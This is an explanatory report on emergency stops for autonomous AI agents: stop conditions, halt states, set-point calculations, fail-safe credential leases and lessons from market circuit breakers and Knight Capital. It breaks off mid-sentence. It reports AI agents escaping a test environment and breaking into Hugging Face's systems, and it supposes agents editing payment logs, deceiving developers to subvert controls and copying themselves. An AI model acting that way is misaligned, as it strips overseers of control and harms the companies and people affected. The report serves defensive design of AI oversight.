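# Emergency stops for autonomous AI systems: stop conditions, halt states and cutting off access to resources

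## What an emergency stop has to do

An emergency stop brings a machine or process to a safe condition when the ordinary way of switching it off would be too slow. Factories, railways, chemical plants and escalators have long had them, often as a red button that anyone nearby may press. For an autonomous AI system, the emergency stop is the whole chain that detects danger, decides to stop, and removes the system's ability to act. It matters most for terminal risks, meaning risks of harm that nobody can undo or recover from, because people can repair other harms after a late stop.

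News coverage and bills proposed in 2026 mostly use the term "kill switch", which suggests a single button. In Hall's September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI contrasts AI with a factory, where one big switch shuts off every machine. He thinks such a switch for AI is still closer to an aspiration.

One part of the factory idea also applies to AI systems. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper that tests kill switches on AI agents, describes the industrial version as a property of the environment a process runs in, rather than of the process itself. A lathe's stop button, for example, works regardless of what the lathe is doing. For an AI system's stop to work the same way, it must act on the things around the AI model.

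Most AI systems that cause harm currently keep running. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models from rival laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. When someone could have stopped an agentic system (one that takes actions itself) but nobody did, the reason was usually a lack of technical capacity rather than legal authority.

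### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, also called the orchestrator, which is the ordinary program that has to surround the model. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, performs the actions the reply specifies, adds the results to the next request, and repeats this until the task is over.

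The model chooses actions and the orchestrator carries them out. In Perez's example, a model that "sends" an email has only output a request, and nothing is sent until the program with access to the mail account executes it. To carry out actions, the orchestrator needs tools (functions that place an order, say, or query a database), credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program use an account or service), a network connection and computing power. The model and the orchestrator usually run on servers belonging to different firms.

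Someone outside the model can take each of these away. A careful designer also adds an enforcement point, a component outside the model that every action must pass through and that can block any action.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that an always-on agent is inactive most of the time. A message, a timer or the end of a background job puts an event into an inbox, usually a database table. A worker program picks up the event and starts a run, and the agent does the task, saves what it will need later and is inactive again until the next event. This makes the agent harder to stop, because there may be no running process to kill at a given moment, yet the agent will start working again when the next event arrives.

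Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent for purchasing. Stock readings, price changes and supplier messages reach it so often, day and night, that it is rarely idle. It makes two calls a second to suppliers' systems, or 7,200 an hour. Most are price queries, and the rest are orders and payments. It can spend up to $2,000 a minute, or $120,000 an hour. It has a login for each supplier and a credential for payments, starts sub-agents to negotiate with particular suppliers, and keeps a schedule of repeat orders.

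The company can fix many of the mistakes this agent might make by cancelling an order or sending goods back. Those remedies don't help if the agent has transferred money to a fraudster who has already moved it on, or sent a confidential bid to a competitor.

### Pausing, refusing, halting and shutting down

"Stop" can mean several things. Pausing suspends the work but leaves everything in place, including the agent's credentials, so that the agent can resume from the same point. Refusing blocks one action. For example, the enforcement point rejects an order for 10,000 valves, but the agent keeps working and may well try another order. Halting removes the agent's ability to take any action and keeps it in a halt state until someone deliberately releases it. Retiring shuts the agent down for good, and the operator deletes its accounts and schedules.

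An emergency stop halts the system rather than pausing it. A pause may be a sensible first response to an alarm that may be false, but it leaves the system's payment credential valid.

Even the milder operations are less dependable than their names. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, wrote down what an operator would reasonably expect of them:

- While a run waits for approval, none of the actions under control takes effect.
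- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Resuming a run does not carry out any action twice.
- Once the operator sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, nothing further takes effect.

Khan then tested six widely used open-source frameworks, the libraries developers use to build orchestrators. None met the whole list. In all five that have an approval gate, the gate held back only its own branch of the work, and an action running in parallel went ahead during the pause. With the purchasing agent, a payment from the same batch would go out while a manager was still reading the request to approve an order.

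Those tests used small fixed programs with no AI model in them, so they show that the fault exists but not how often it occurs in practice. Khan also let live models drive unmodified frameworks on tasks chosen to measure the problem, and actions got past the gate in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the fault was not triggered. An agent that handles many suppliers in parallel is probably closer to the tasks that triggered it.

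### From detector to restart

An emergency stop has five links: a detector, a decision, a cut-off, a halt state and a restart.

The detector measures something and compares it with a stop condition, a test stated in advance, such as "a payment to a supplier that nobody has approved". A rule or a person then decides whether to stop the agent. When the stop fires, which engineers call a trip, the cut-off removes the agent's access. In the halt state, the stop must latch, meaning it holds even after the alarming condition clears. A simpler fallback controller may keep essential work going in the meantime. To restart the agent, someone first finds out what it left unfinished, then restores its access.

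A good cut-off is no help if an earlier step fails, such as the decision to use it. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The danger was in plain view and the marked stop button was within reach, but none of them pressed it.

OpenAI rebuilt its process for stopping agents after its own agents got out of a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This is a good default because staff have to pause the activity if they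 are unsure. Whether 30 minutes is acceptable depends on what the agent can do in that time.

For the purchasing agent the sum is easy. If detection, decision and cut-off take *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ minutes, then the most it can spend before the stop takes hold is

$2,000 × (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃),

plus the value of any in-flight actions, those already sent or begun when the stop fires. A 30-minute human check by itself allows up to $60,000 and 3,600 calls. OpenAI needed 2.5 hours to stop another agent that had reached the internet, as Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported. The same delay here would allow $300,000 and 18,000 calls. These are ceilings, and a real fault might cost far less. But shaving a second off the cut-off does very little while the decision takes half an hour.

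### Why turning off the model may not be enough

Suppose the manufacturer asks the model's provider to stop answering the purchasing agent. The model produces no new choices, but the orchestrator and every tool call it has already issued are still running.

Joshi found a small example of this problem while testing a self-built orchestrator. In all three trials, Joshi interrupted the program during a 30-second command, and it immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion". Each time, the command still ran to the end and had its full effect. The test covered only one mode of one program, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that a message confirming a stop can arrive half a minute before the work ends.

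Ordinary fault handling makes stopping a system harder. Because outages are common, many orchestrators retry or switch to a backup model when a model fails to answer. They can treat a provider's refusal to answer as another outage. Joshi lists a related fault in which a stop arrives while the program is waiting to retry or switching to a backup, and the program handles the stop as a failure.

An emergency stop has to reach the orchestrator, the sub-agents, the running jobs, the scheduler and the inbox, because work that the agent has handed on can continue without it. A sub-agent may use a different model and its own credentials. A background job that updates 5,000 prices needs no model once it has begun. The scheduler will keep placing repeat orders, and events that pile up in the inbox will start new runs as soon as any model is available again. Joshi's rule is that after a stop no tool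 starts and no new request goes to a model. The program checks for a stop before each tool call and model request, not just once per step.

Orders that suppliers have already accepted are beyond the reach of any of this. Someone has to deal with them one by one afterwards.

### Stop categories and the fail-safe principle

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories based on how abruptly a machine stops. Each has a rough equivalent in software.

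A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the moving parts. The software equivalent is to kill the orchestrator's processes and revoke its credentials immediately, even if an action is in progress. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then removes the power. In software, the enforcement point would refuse new actions, allow a few seconds for those in progress to finish or for the orchestrator to cancel them, and then revoke the orchestrator's access. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on, much as a pause holds an agent between two steps with its logins still valid. The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

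Category 0 is not always the safest choice. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after losing power, while a motor that still has power can brake it sooner. Similarly, an orchestrator that is shut off instantly cannot cancel the orders it placed ten seconds ago. However, a category 1 stop gives a faulty system a little more time with its access intact, so that time has to be short, and the stop has to remove access at the end whether or not the cleanup succeeded.

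Both kinds of stop depend on a signal getting through, and a broken wire can block it. The fail-safe principle is that losing power, a signal or a component should lead to the safe state. In the classic circuit, current flows through the closed contacts of the stop button to a coil, whose magnetism holds a switch in the motor's power line closed against a spring. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, the spring opens the switch and the motor loses its power. A cut wire or a failed supply has the same result. If pressing the button instead sent a current to stop the machine, a broken wire would go unnoticed until someone needed the button.

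The drawback is false trips, because a loose connection now halts production. The circuit also doesn't cover every fault. After many operations, the switch's contacts can weld together, so the machine keeps running even when the button is pressed. Safety relays guard against this by using two switches in series and checking that both have opened before the machine can start again.

Software can copy the circuit by making permission expire unless it is renewed. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. On a smaller scale, the manufacturer could put the agent's payment credential on a one-minute lease that a supervising program has to renew. If the supervisor crashes, the agent can spend at most another $2,000 before the lease expires. A supervisor that keeps renewing the lease without checking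 anything would be the equivalent of the welded contact.

### Where a cut can fall

In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji. It sorts the ways to cut off an AI system by level, from the software that runs an agent down to the physical equipment. At every level, the cut can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the entire building.

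Products already offer the same range of stops in software. Axios describes one from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials involved. Perez adds tool interfaces as a separate place to cut off access, and lists what each cutoff fails to stop.

| Level | Narrow cut | Broad cut | What may continue |
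|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | One request or session | Every agent in a company account | Jobs already started; a new copy of the program on another server |
| Tools and credentials | One tool | Every tool the agent uses | Retries, or the same task through another route |
| Access to the model | One customer | Every customer | The orchestrator and the calls it has issued |
| Network | One internet address | Links between many addresses | Work inside the disconnected machines |
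| Chips and power | One chip | A whole data centre | Copies elsewhere; orders and payments already made |

Cutting a data centre's grid power does not necessarily shut it down quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off is technically trivial, since it only requires unplugging a cable, but that a global one would be almost impossible.

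Each level also has its own owner, who may not be the AI's developer. The manufacturer controls the purchasing agent's orchestrator and can halt a session itself. It needs the provider to cut off the model, and it may need a cloud company to disconnect a server in a building shared with other customers. Feldgoise and colleagues note that broader cuts do more collateral damage, but that several of them may be needed together if an agent has escaped its environment without its operator's knowledge.

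In their account, before anyone orders the stop, someone has to know where the incident originates, which cut would end it with the least disruption, who controls that cut and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The manufacturer can settle nearly all of this in advance. To verify the result, it should check the suppliers' logs as well as its own, where calls should drop from two a second to none.

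## Setting the conditions that trigger a stop

Every cut-off needs a stop condition to trigger it. For a terminal risk, the condition has to be something that happens before the harm and that a machine can measure, because stopping after the harm is too late.

Suppose the manufacturer could survive losing $100,000 to fraud through its purchasing agent, but losing more would bankrupt it. A program can easily test whether losses have passed $100,000, but by then it is too late to prevent bankruptcy. The company needs to know the latest point at which stopping the agent would still keep losses within that amount.

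### The recoverable set

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, has a precise version of this idea. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) call a robot's state recoverable if they can certify that switching to a trusted recovery mode will bring the robot safely back to a reference path. They tested this on a full-size autonomous racecar in the rain. One controller drove at the limits of handling while a monitor checked whether recovery was still possible, and the recovery mode repeatedly brought the car back.

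Their proof concerns only the recovery mode. If the car is close enough to the reference path at time τ, when the recovery mode takes over, then its distance *d* from the path at any later time *t* satisfies

*d*(*t*) ≤ *d*(τ) × exp(−γ(*t* − τ)),

where γ is the rate at which the recovery mode closes the gap. Nothing in this inequality depends on the aggressive controller, which could be a neural network that nobody understands. This is attractive for AI agents, because an engineer can analyse a small stopping program far more easily than a language model.

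*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three methods of this kind, defines the recoverable set using a safe set, a target set and a backup policy, which is the fixed procedure that takes over. The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup policy keeps the system inside the safe set for a given time and leaves it in the target set at the end. The viable set, or viability kernel, is broader and contains every state from which some course of action would keep the system safe. But an operator in an emergency has only the stop that someone has built, so the recoverable set is the one to use.

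For the purchasing agent, the safe set is every state with no more than $100,000 lost, the target is an agent with no access and no payments on the way, and the backup policy is the emergency stop. An agent that has paid $80,000 to fraudsters is still in the safe set. But if it pays out $2,000 a minute and a stop takes 12 minutes, it will have paid $104,000 before the stop takes effect. The company isn't bankrupt yet, but it can no longer count on the stop to prevent bankruptcy.

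The stop therefore has to fire before the system leaves the recoverable set, which happens before it leaves the safe set. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about machines with inertia and delays, where a safety controller may take over too late to prevent harm. The paper also shows that with early switching, the safety controller sometimes takes over when the untrusted controller could safely have carried on.

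The stop condition also has to allow for the time between the monitor's checks. In *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming safe robots, the monitor runs at a fixed interval and hands control to the safe controller if the robot could leave the safe region within two intervals. If the monitor tested only one interval ahead, a robot one and a half intervals from the edge would pass and could have only half an interval left at the next check. With the two-interval test, any robot that passes has at least one full interval left at the next check.

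### Calculating the set point

When the danger is a quantity that grows, the edge of the recoverable set is a number. The set point is that number with an allowance for measurement error. Write

- *L* for the limit,
- *r* for the fastest rate at which the quantity can grow,
- *T* for the total response time, from the moment the quantity reaches the set point until the cut-off takes hold,
- *q* for the most that in-flight actions can still add,
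- *e* for the most by which the meter can read low.

When the meter shows *S*, the true value may already be *S* + *e*. By the time the cut-off takes hold, it may have grown by *rT*, and the in-flight actions may then add *q*. The total must not exceed *L*, so the highest safe set point is

*S* = *L* − *rT* − *q* − *e*.

The manufacturer can't measure fraud directly, so it counts all the payments that nobody has checked yet, since any of them might be fraudulent. The limit is $100,000 and the worst rate is $2,000 a minute. The response takes 12 minutes: up to one for the meter to update, ten for a person to decide and one to cut off access. Another $15,000 may be in flight, and the meter may miss $5,000. So

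*S* = $100,000 − ($2,000 × 12) − $15,000 − $5,000 = $56,000.

At full speed, the agent reaches the stop threshold in 28 minutes, so someone has to check payments at least that often or ordinary business will trigger the stop.

Each minute of response time lowers the set point by $2,000. If a rule makes the decision instantly, the response takes two minutes and the set point rises to $76,000. If a person has 30 minutes to decide, the set point drops to $16,000. It reaches zero with a total response of 40 minutes, and would be minus $220,000 with the 2.5 hours that OpenAI took to stop one of its agents. A negative set point means that no threshold, however low, can protect the company, which would have to speed up the response or slow down the agent. If the agent were slowed to $500 a minute, even a 2.5-hour response would leave a set point of $5,000.

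All of this depends on *r* being a true maximum, so the enforcement point has to cap the sub-agents' combined spending at $2,000 a minute. The busiest minute in last month's logs isn't a reliable maximum, because a malfunctioning agent may well spend faster than it ever has.

US law requires nuclear plants to do a similar calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires automatic protection to correct a problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit (*Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation*, 2021). The International Society of Automation's recommended practice (ISA, 2000) places an "analytical limit" between the set point and the safety limit. Protection that starts by the analytical limit still works in time, and the set point is lower to allow for instrument error. The purchasing agent's analytical limit would be $61,000, and the $5,000 metering error brings the set point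 down to $56,000.

The standard that the NRC endorses calls for the error allowance to cover the random error with 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level. If there is too little data to show this, engineers must use a bounding estimate and document the reasons for it.

Instruments also drift. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months but has to run for 24 months between calibrations. Adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives 1%. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 0.5%, which is reasonable if the drift in each period is independent of the last, but too low if the instrument keeps drifting the same way. A software meter can drift too, for example when the company adds a payment method that the meter doesn't count.

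### Six kinds of condition and what they miss

A limit on a quantity or rate, like the $56,000, is the easiest condition to test, but it misses harm that stays below the limit or isn't measured in the same units. An agent that overpays every supplier by 2% may never reach the limit, and sending a confidential bid to a competitor costs nothing at the time. If the limit applies to each sub-agent separately, ten sub-agents could spend $55,000 each, or $550,000 in total, without triggering a stop.

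*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in the rules on when AI developers must report incidents. The rules apply to each incident separately. In one of the paper's ten test cases, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour, and each image might count as only a moderate harm by itself. The EU's rules for financial firms require them to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. An emergency stop can do the same by keeping one total for all the sub-agents.

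A second kind of condition is a list of forbidden actions, especially irreversible ones, such as paying an account that nobody has approved. A single attempt can trip the stop even if the enforcement point blocks the action, because the attempt is evidence that something has already gone wrong. The weakness of this approach is that the list's author has to foresee every route to the harm. For example, an agent that can't pay a stranger might still order goods from an approved supplier for delivery to the stranger's address.

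An invariant is a statement that should always be true while the system is healthy, such as "every payment matches an order" or "the company's ledger agrees with the bank's". Checking invariants can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but a fake invoice that matches a fake order breaks no invariant. If the company compares the ledgers only at night, the delay can add as much as a day to *T*, which puts the set point far below zero.

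All of these checks depend on monitoring, so losing it should also trip the stop. A heartbeat is a regular signal that all is well, and a watchdog is a timer that acts when the signal doesn't arrive. A watchdog that waits for three missed heartbeats won't halt the business over one network glitch. If heartbeats come every ten seconds, that wait adds about 30 seconds to the response, or $1,000. As with a lease, the signal can keep coming from a program that checks nothing useful, such as one that compares payments with an empty list of suspects.

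Some dangers, such as an email that gives away a trade secret, are hard to define with a rule. For these, a developer can use a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text or action is to be harmful. Classifiers tend to miss harms unlike their training examples, and because real emergencies are rare, even a good classifier may raise mostly false alarms. The set-point formula doesn't help with choosing the threshold, because it relies on a limit to how fast the measured value can change. A bank balance has such a limit, but a classifier can score one email 0.02 and the next 0.98.

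Evidence that the agent is interfering with its safeguards, such as an attempt to edit the payment log, should trip the stop however little the agent has spent. The $56,000 set point assumes that the meter is wrong by at most $5,000, which fails if the agent can change the meter's reading. This condition misses interference that leaves no trace. A bug that damages the log will also sometimes trigger it, but stopping is still sensible because nobody can tell what the agent is doing.

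Gomez and colleagues found that only one of the reporting triggers in the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, currently works without confirmed harm. It covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert controls.

A program must be able to evaluate any stop condition in time, using data it has. Many legal thresholds fail this test because they are too vague. The EU AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", but Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have no way to measure seriousness. Other thresholds are measurable but too slow for a stop. Under the EU's financial rules, an incident counts if it lasts more than 24 hours. That works for deciding what to report, but the purchasing agent could spend $2.88 million in that time.

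Some harms are always present to some degree, so a trigger based on their presence would fire permanently. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues propose a trigger based on abnormal changes in rate, severity or distribution, much as banks monitor fraud losses against a baseline. The company whose agent overpays by 2% could similarly set a tolerance for the average overpayment and act when the average exceeds it.

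### Harms that give no warning

The set-point formula works only with a quantity that climbs towards the limit, and some terminal harms have no such quantity. If the harm is an agent sending a confidential bid to a competitor, the count of leaked bids stays at zero until it is too late, so no threshold on that count can help. With a limit of zero leaks and an in-flight email that can add one, the formula gives a set point of minus one.

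The company has to prohibit this kind of action in advance. The enforcement point can refuse to send bid documents to any address that isn't on a short list, or the company can deny the agent access to the documents. Either way, the protection doesn't depend on how quickly anyone responds.

Theft of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is a similar case with much more at stake. The developer can't get the stolen copies back, and any harm that follows will probably happen on machines the developer can't monitor. Yet under SB 53 the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves death, injury or property damage.

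Gomez and colleagues argue for acting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the resulting harm. Their precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. That rule works because one case comes early in an epidemic, but the first theft of a model's weights may be the whole disaster, so a stop triggered by it can only limit what happens next.

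Prohibiting an action means that a person has to do it instead. Making the action reversible is sometimes less work. For example, if the bank holds the agent's payments to new suppliers for 24 hours, a threshold can trigger a stop while the manufacturer still has time to cancel a bad payment.

### Trading halts as working thresholds

Stock markets have used automatic stop conditions since the 1980s, and there are good records of what happened when they were triggered. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the US government's website for investors, describes the US rules. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading halts for 15 minutes. A 13% fall causes another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards. Unlike an emergency stop, which stays in force until someone resets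 it, the shorter halts end on a timer.

These numbers came from trial and error, and the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history. The group's members came from the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and its advisers came from large investment and trading firms.

| Adopted | Falls that trigger a halt | Background |
|---|---|---|
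| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow Jones index, then about 12% and 19% | The Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points, then about 5.4% and 8.5% | The Dow had roughly tripled, which had shrunk 250 points to about 4% |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | The first halt, in October 1997, came after a fall of only 4.5% |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | The Dow fell about 9% within minutes in May 2010 and no halt followed |

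Trading-halt thresholds set in index points became smaller in percentage terms as the stock market rose, until one halted trading after a fall that US regulators' staff judged too small to justify it. A fixed dollar limit for an AI agent would also become too tight if the company's normal spending doubled. The 2010 crash exposed a different mistake, which was to apply a threshold for only part of the day. The 10% threshold applied only until 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32, so even a 10% fall, which was larger than the actual one, wouldn't have halted trading.

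The current system was first tested in March 2020, when the 7% level tripped four times in ten days. On 16 March it tripped one second after the market opened. More than 9,000 stocks halted promptly each time, but trading on the futures exchange CME continued for about a minute. CME didn't receive the automatic signal, so its staff waited to hear of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts. These delays and late trades are examples of the response time and in-flight actions in the formula, although the options exchanges could undo their late trades and a company often can't undo a payment.

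China's experience was much worse. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in its CSI 300 index and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times of the halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit 5% at 1:12 p.m. and 7% at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the regulator said that the circuit breaker had amplified volatility.

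### The magnet effect

A market circuit breaker might make a price fall worse. Traders who fear being unable to sell during a halt may sell before it, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The evidence from China partly supports it. Jian and colleagues compared index futures in the ten trading days before the breaker with the four days when it was in force. Prices jumped in 13 of 2,700 one-minute intervals (0.48%) before the breaker and in 10 of 624 (1.60%) while it was in force. Jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold. In a comparison period when the market fell just as far without a breaker, the distance to the same level made no difference. But the researchers found no increase near the threshold in volatility or in the chance that prices would fall further, and ten jumps over four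 days is a small sample. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

Some American evidence also supports this. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes work by Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors. In their model, investors will pay less for shares that they may soon be unable to sell, so prices fall faster near the threshold. They also found that the volatility of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 rose at an increasing rate as the market approached a breaker. This fits the model, but markets are usually more volatile during steep falls anyway, so it doesn't show that the breaker caused the rise.

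The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% before turning around. On 16 March it fell as far as 12.18% after the first halt but didn't reach 13%. On the other three days with halts, it kept falling after trading resumed and was down 8% to 10% at its lowest, which suggests it would have fallen past 7% anyway. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% level, which the market didn't approach. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders tended to hold back just before the March 2020 halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. Both findings come from bodies that represent exchanges, which benefit if the system looks sound, but the price figures are easy to check.

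Thresholds probably do harm when they are set too close to ordinary market movements. BOFIT noted that China's circuit breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer before its launch. The S&P 500 fell by 7% within a day only 16 times between 1962 and the Working Group's report. Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility and monitoring both the price and direct signs of disorderly trading.

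A magnet effect requires participants who know about the threshold and have a reason to act before it is reached, so a nuclear reactor can't produce one. An AI agent that has a task to finish and can see its own running total might rush its remaining payments as the total nears $56,000. This is speculative, but the set point already allows for such a rush as long as the enforcement point limits spending to $2,000 a minute.

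### Missing thresholds for loss of control

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined what governments and companies would do if human oversight failed to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Experts disagree on the best warning signs and on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control. According to the report, containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. In control-theory terms, the system would already have left the recoverable set.

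AI companies do set capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and which they can test for before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found such thresholds in the policies of nine companies. These thresholds don't specify how much unexplained activity by a deployed model is enough for the person on duty to shut it down. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, but as Perez points out, such requirements also rarely specify when someone may use it.

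Stop conditions are hard to set partly because nobody has settled what to measure. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that policymakers lack a shared understanding of "loss of control" that they could act on. Money is easy to count, but the right measure of loss of control might be the number of unauthorised copies of a model, the computers it can use or the credentials it holds.

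Some of these could also grow exponentially. Suppose that unauthorised copies double every 20 minutes, that responders could deal with at most 1,000 of them, and that a response takes two hours. The copies would double six times during the response, a 64-fold increase. The stop therefore has to fire at about 15 copies (1,000 ÷ 64), or fewer to allow for copies that monitoring has missed. If the response takes four hours, the set point falls below one copy, and the only option left is prohibition.

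Two proposals from 2026 would make decisions about loss of control more systematic. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow. These would be modelled on market halts and the rapid shutdown of nuclear reactors. If an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, the paper recommends a planned escalation in which people authorise each step, because an intelligent opponent adapts to each measure. The paper doesn't cover detection, so it doesn't give the values at which the breakers should trip.

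The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to defining a trigger, with seven warning indicators and a severity scale. At level 5, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work, so an emergency stop would have to happen well before that level.

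## Detecting danger and deciding to stop

When an agent meets a stop condition, the harm continues until a person or program has judged the alarm and the cut-off has taken effect. As in the earlier calculation for the purchasing agent, the total harm is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to detect the danger, decide and act. Detection time starts when the harm does, so it includes any time a warning goes unread. The purchasing agent can spend $120,000 if nobody opens a warning for an hour.

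### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at the US broker Knight Capital sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what went wrong in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

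The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally stopped trading once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The eighth server therefore kept trading on orders it had already filled.

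The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's systems began sending employees automatic emails. The 97 emails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions came from.

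Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

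Those positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about one second, so only an automatic stop could have kept Knight near that limit. A person could still have prevented most of the losses. If they grew evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

Knight had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group, but not for the router. In an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, another Knight system used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

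### What the market access rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit set in advance,
- orders whose price or size is outside an appropriate range,
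- orders that appear to be duplicates.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave them to the customer whose orders they check. It must also review all its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

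This rule requires the limit to be applied at an enforcement point, before an order reaches the market. An order that would break the limit is rejected there, and the decision takes almost no time. Knight's limit was only a number that employees were expected to know. The manufacturer could make the same mistake by displaying the purchasing agent's $56,000 set point on a dashboard without connecting it to the program that releases payments.

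Even an automatic limit works only if it is set at a suitable value. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists faults in brokers' controls, including limits that are unreasonable for the firm's business and separate control systems that nobody considers together. Some firms also lack procedures to ensure that temporary changes to limits are reversed. A manager who raises an agent's limit for a busy week could easily forget to lower it again.

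### OpenAI's missed warnings

At OpenAI, the delay lasted weeks. In 2026, the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards switched off. The agents got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the following dates.

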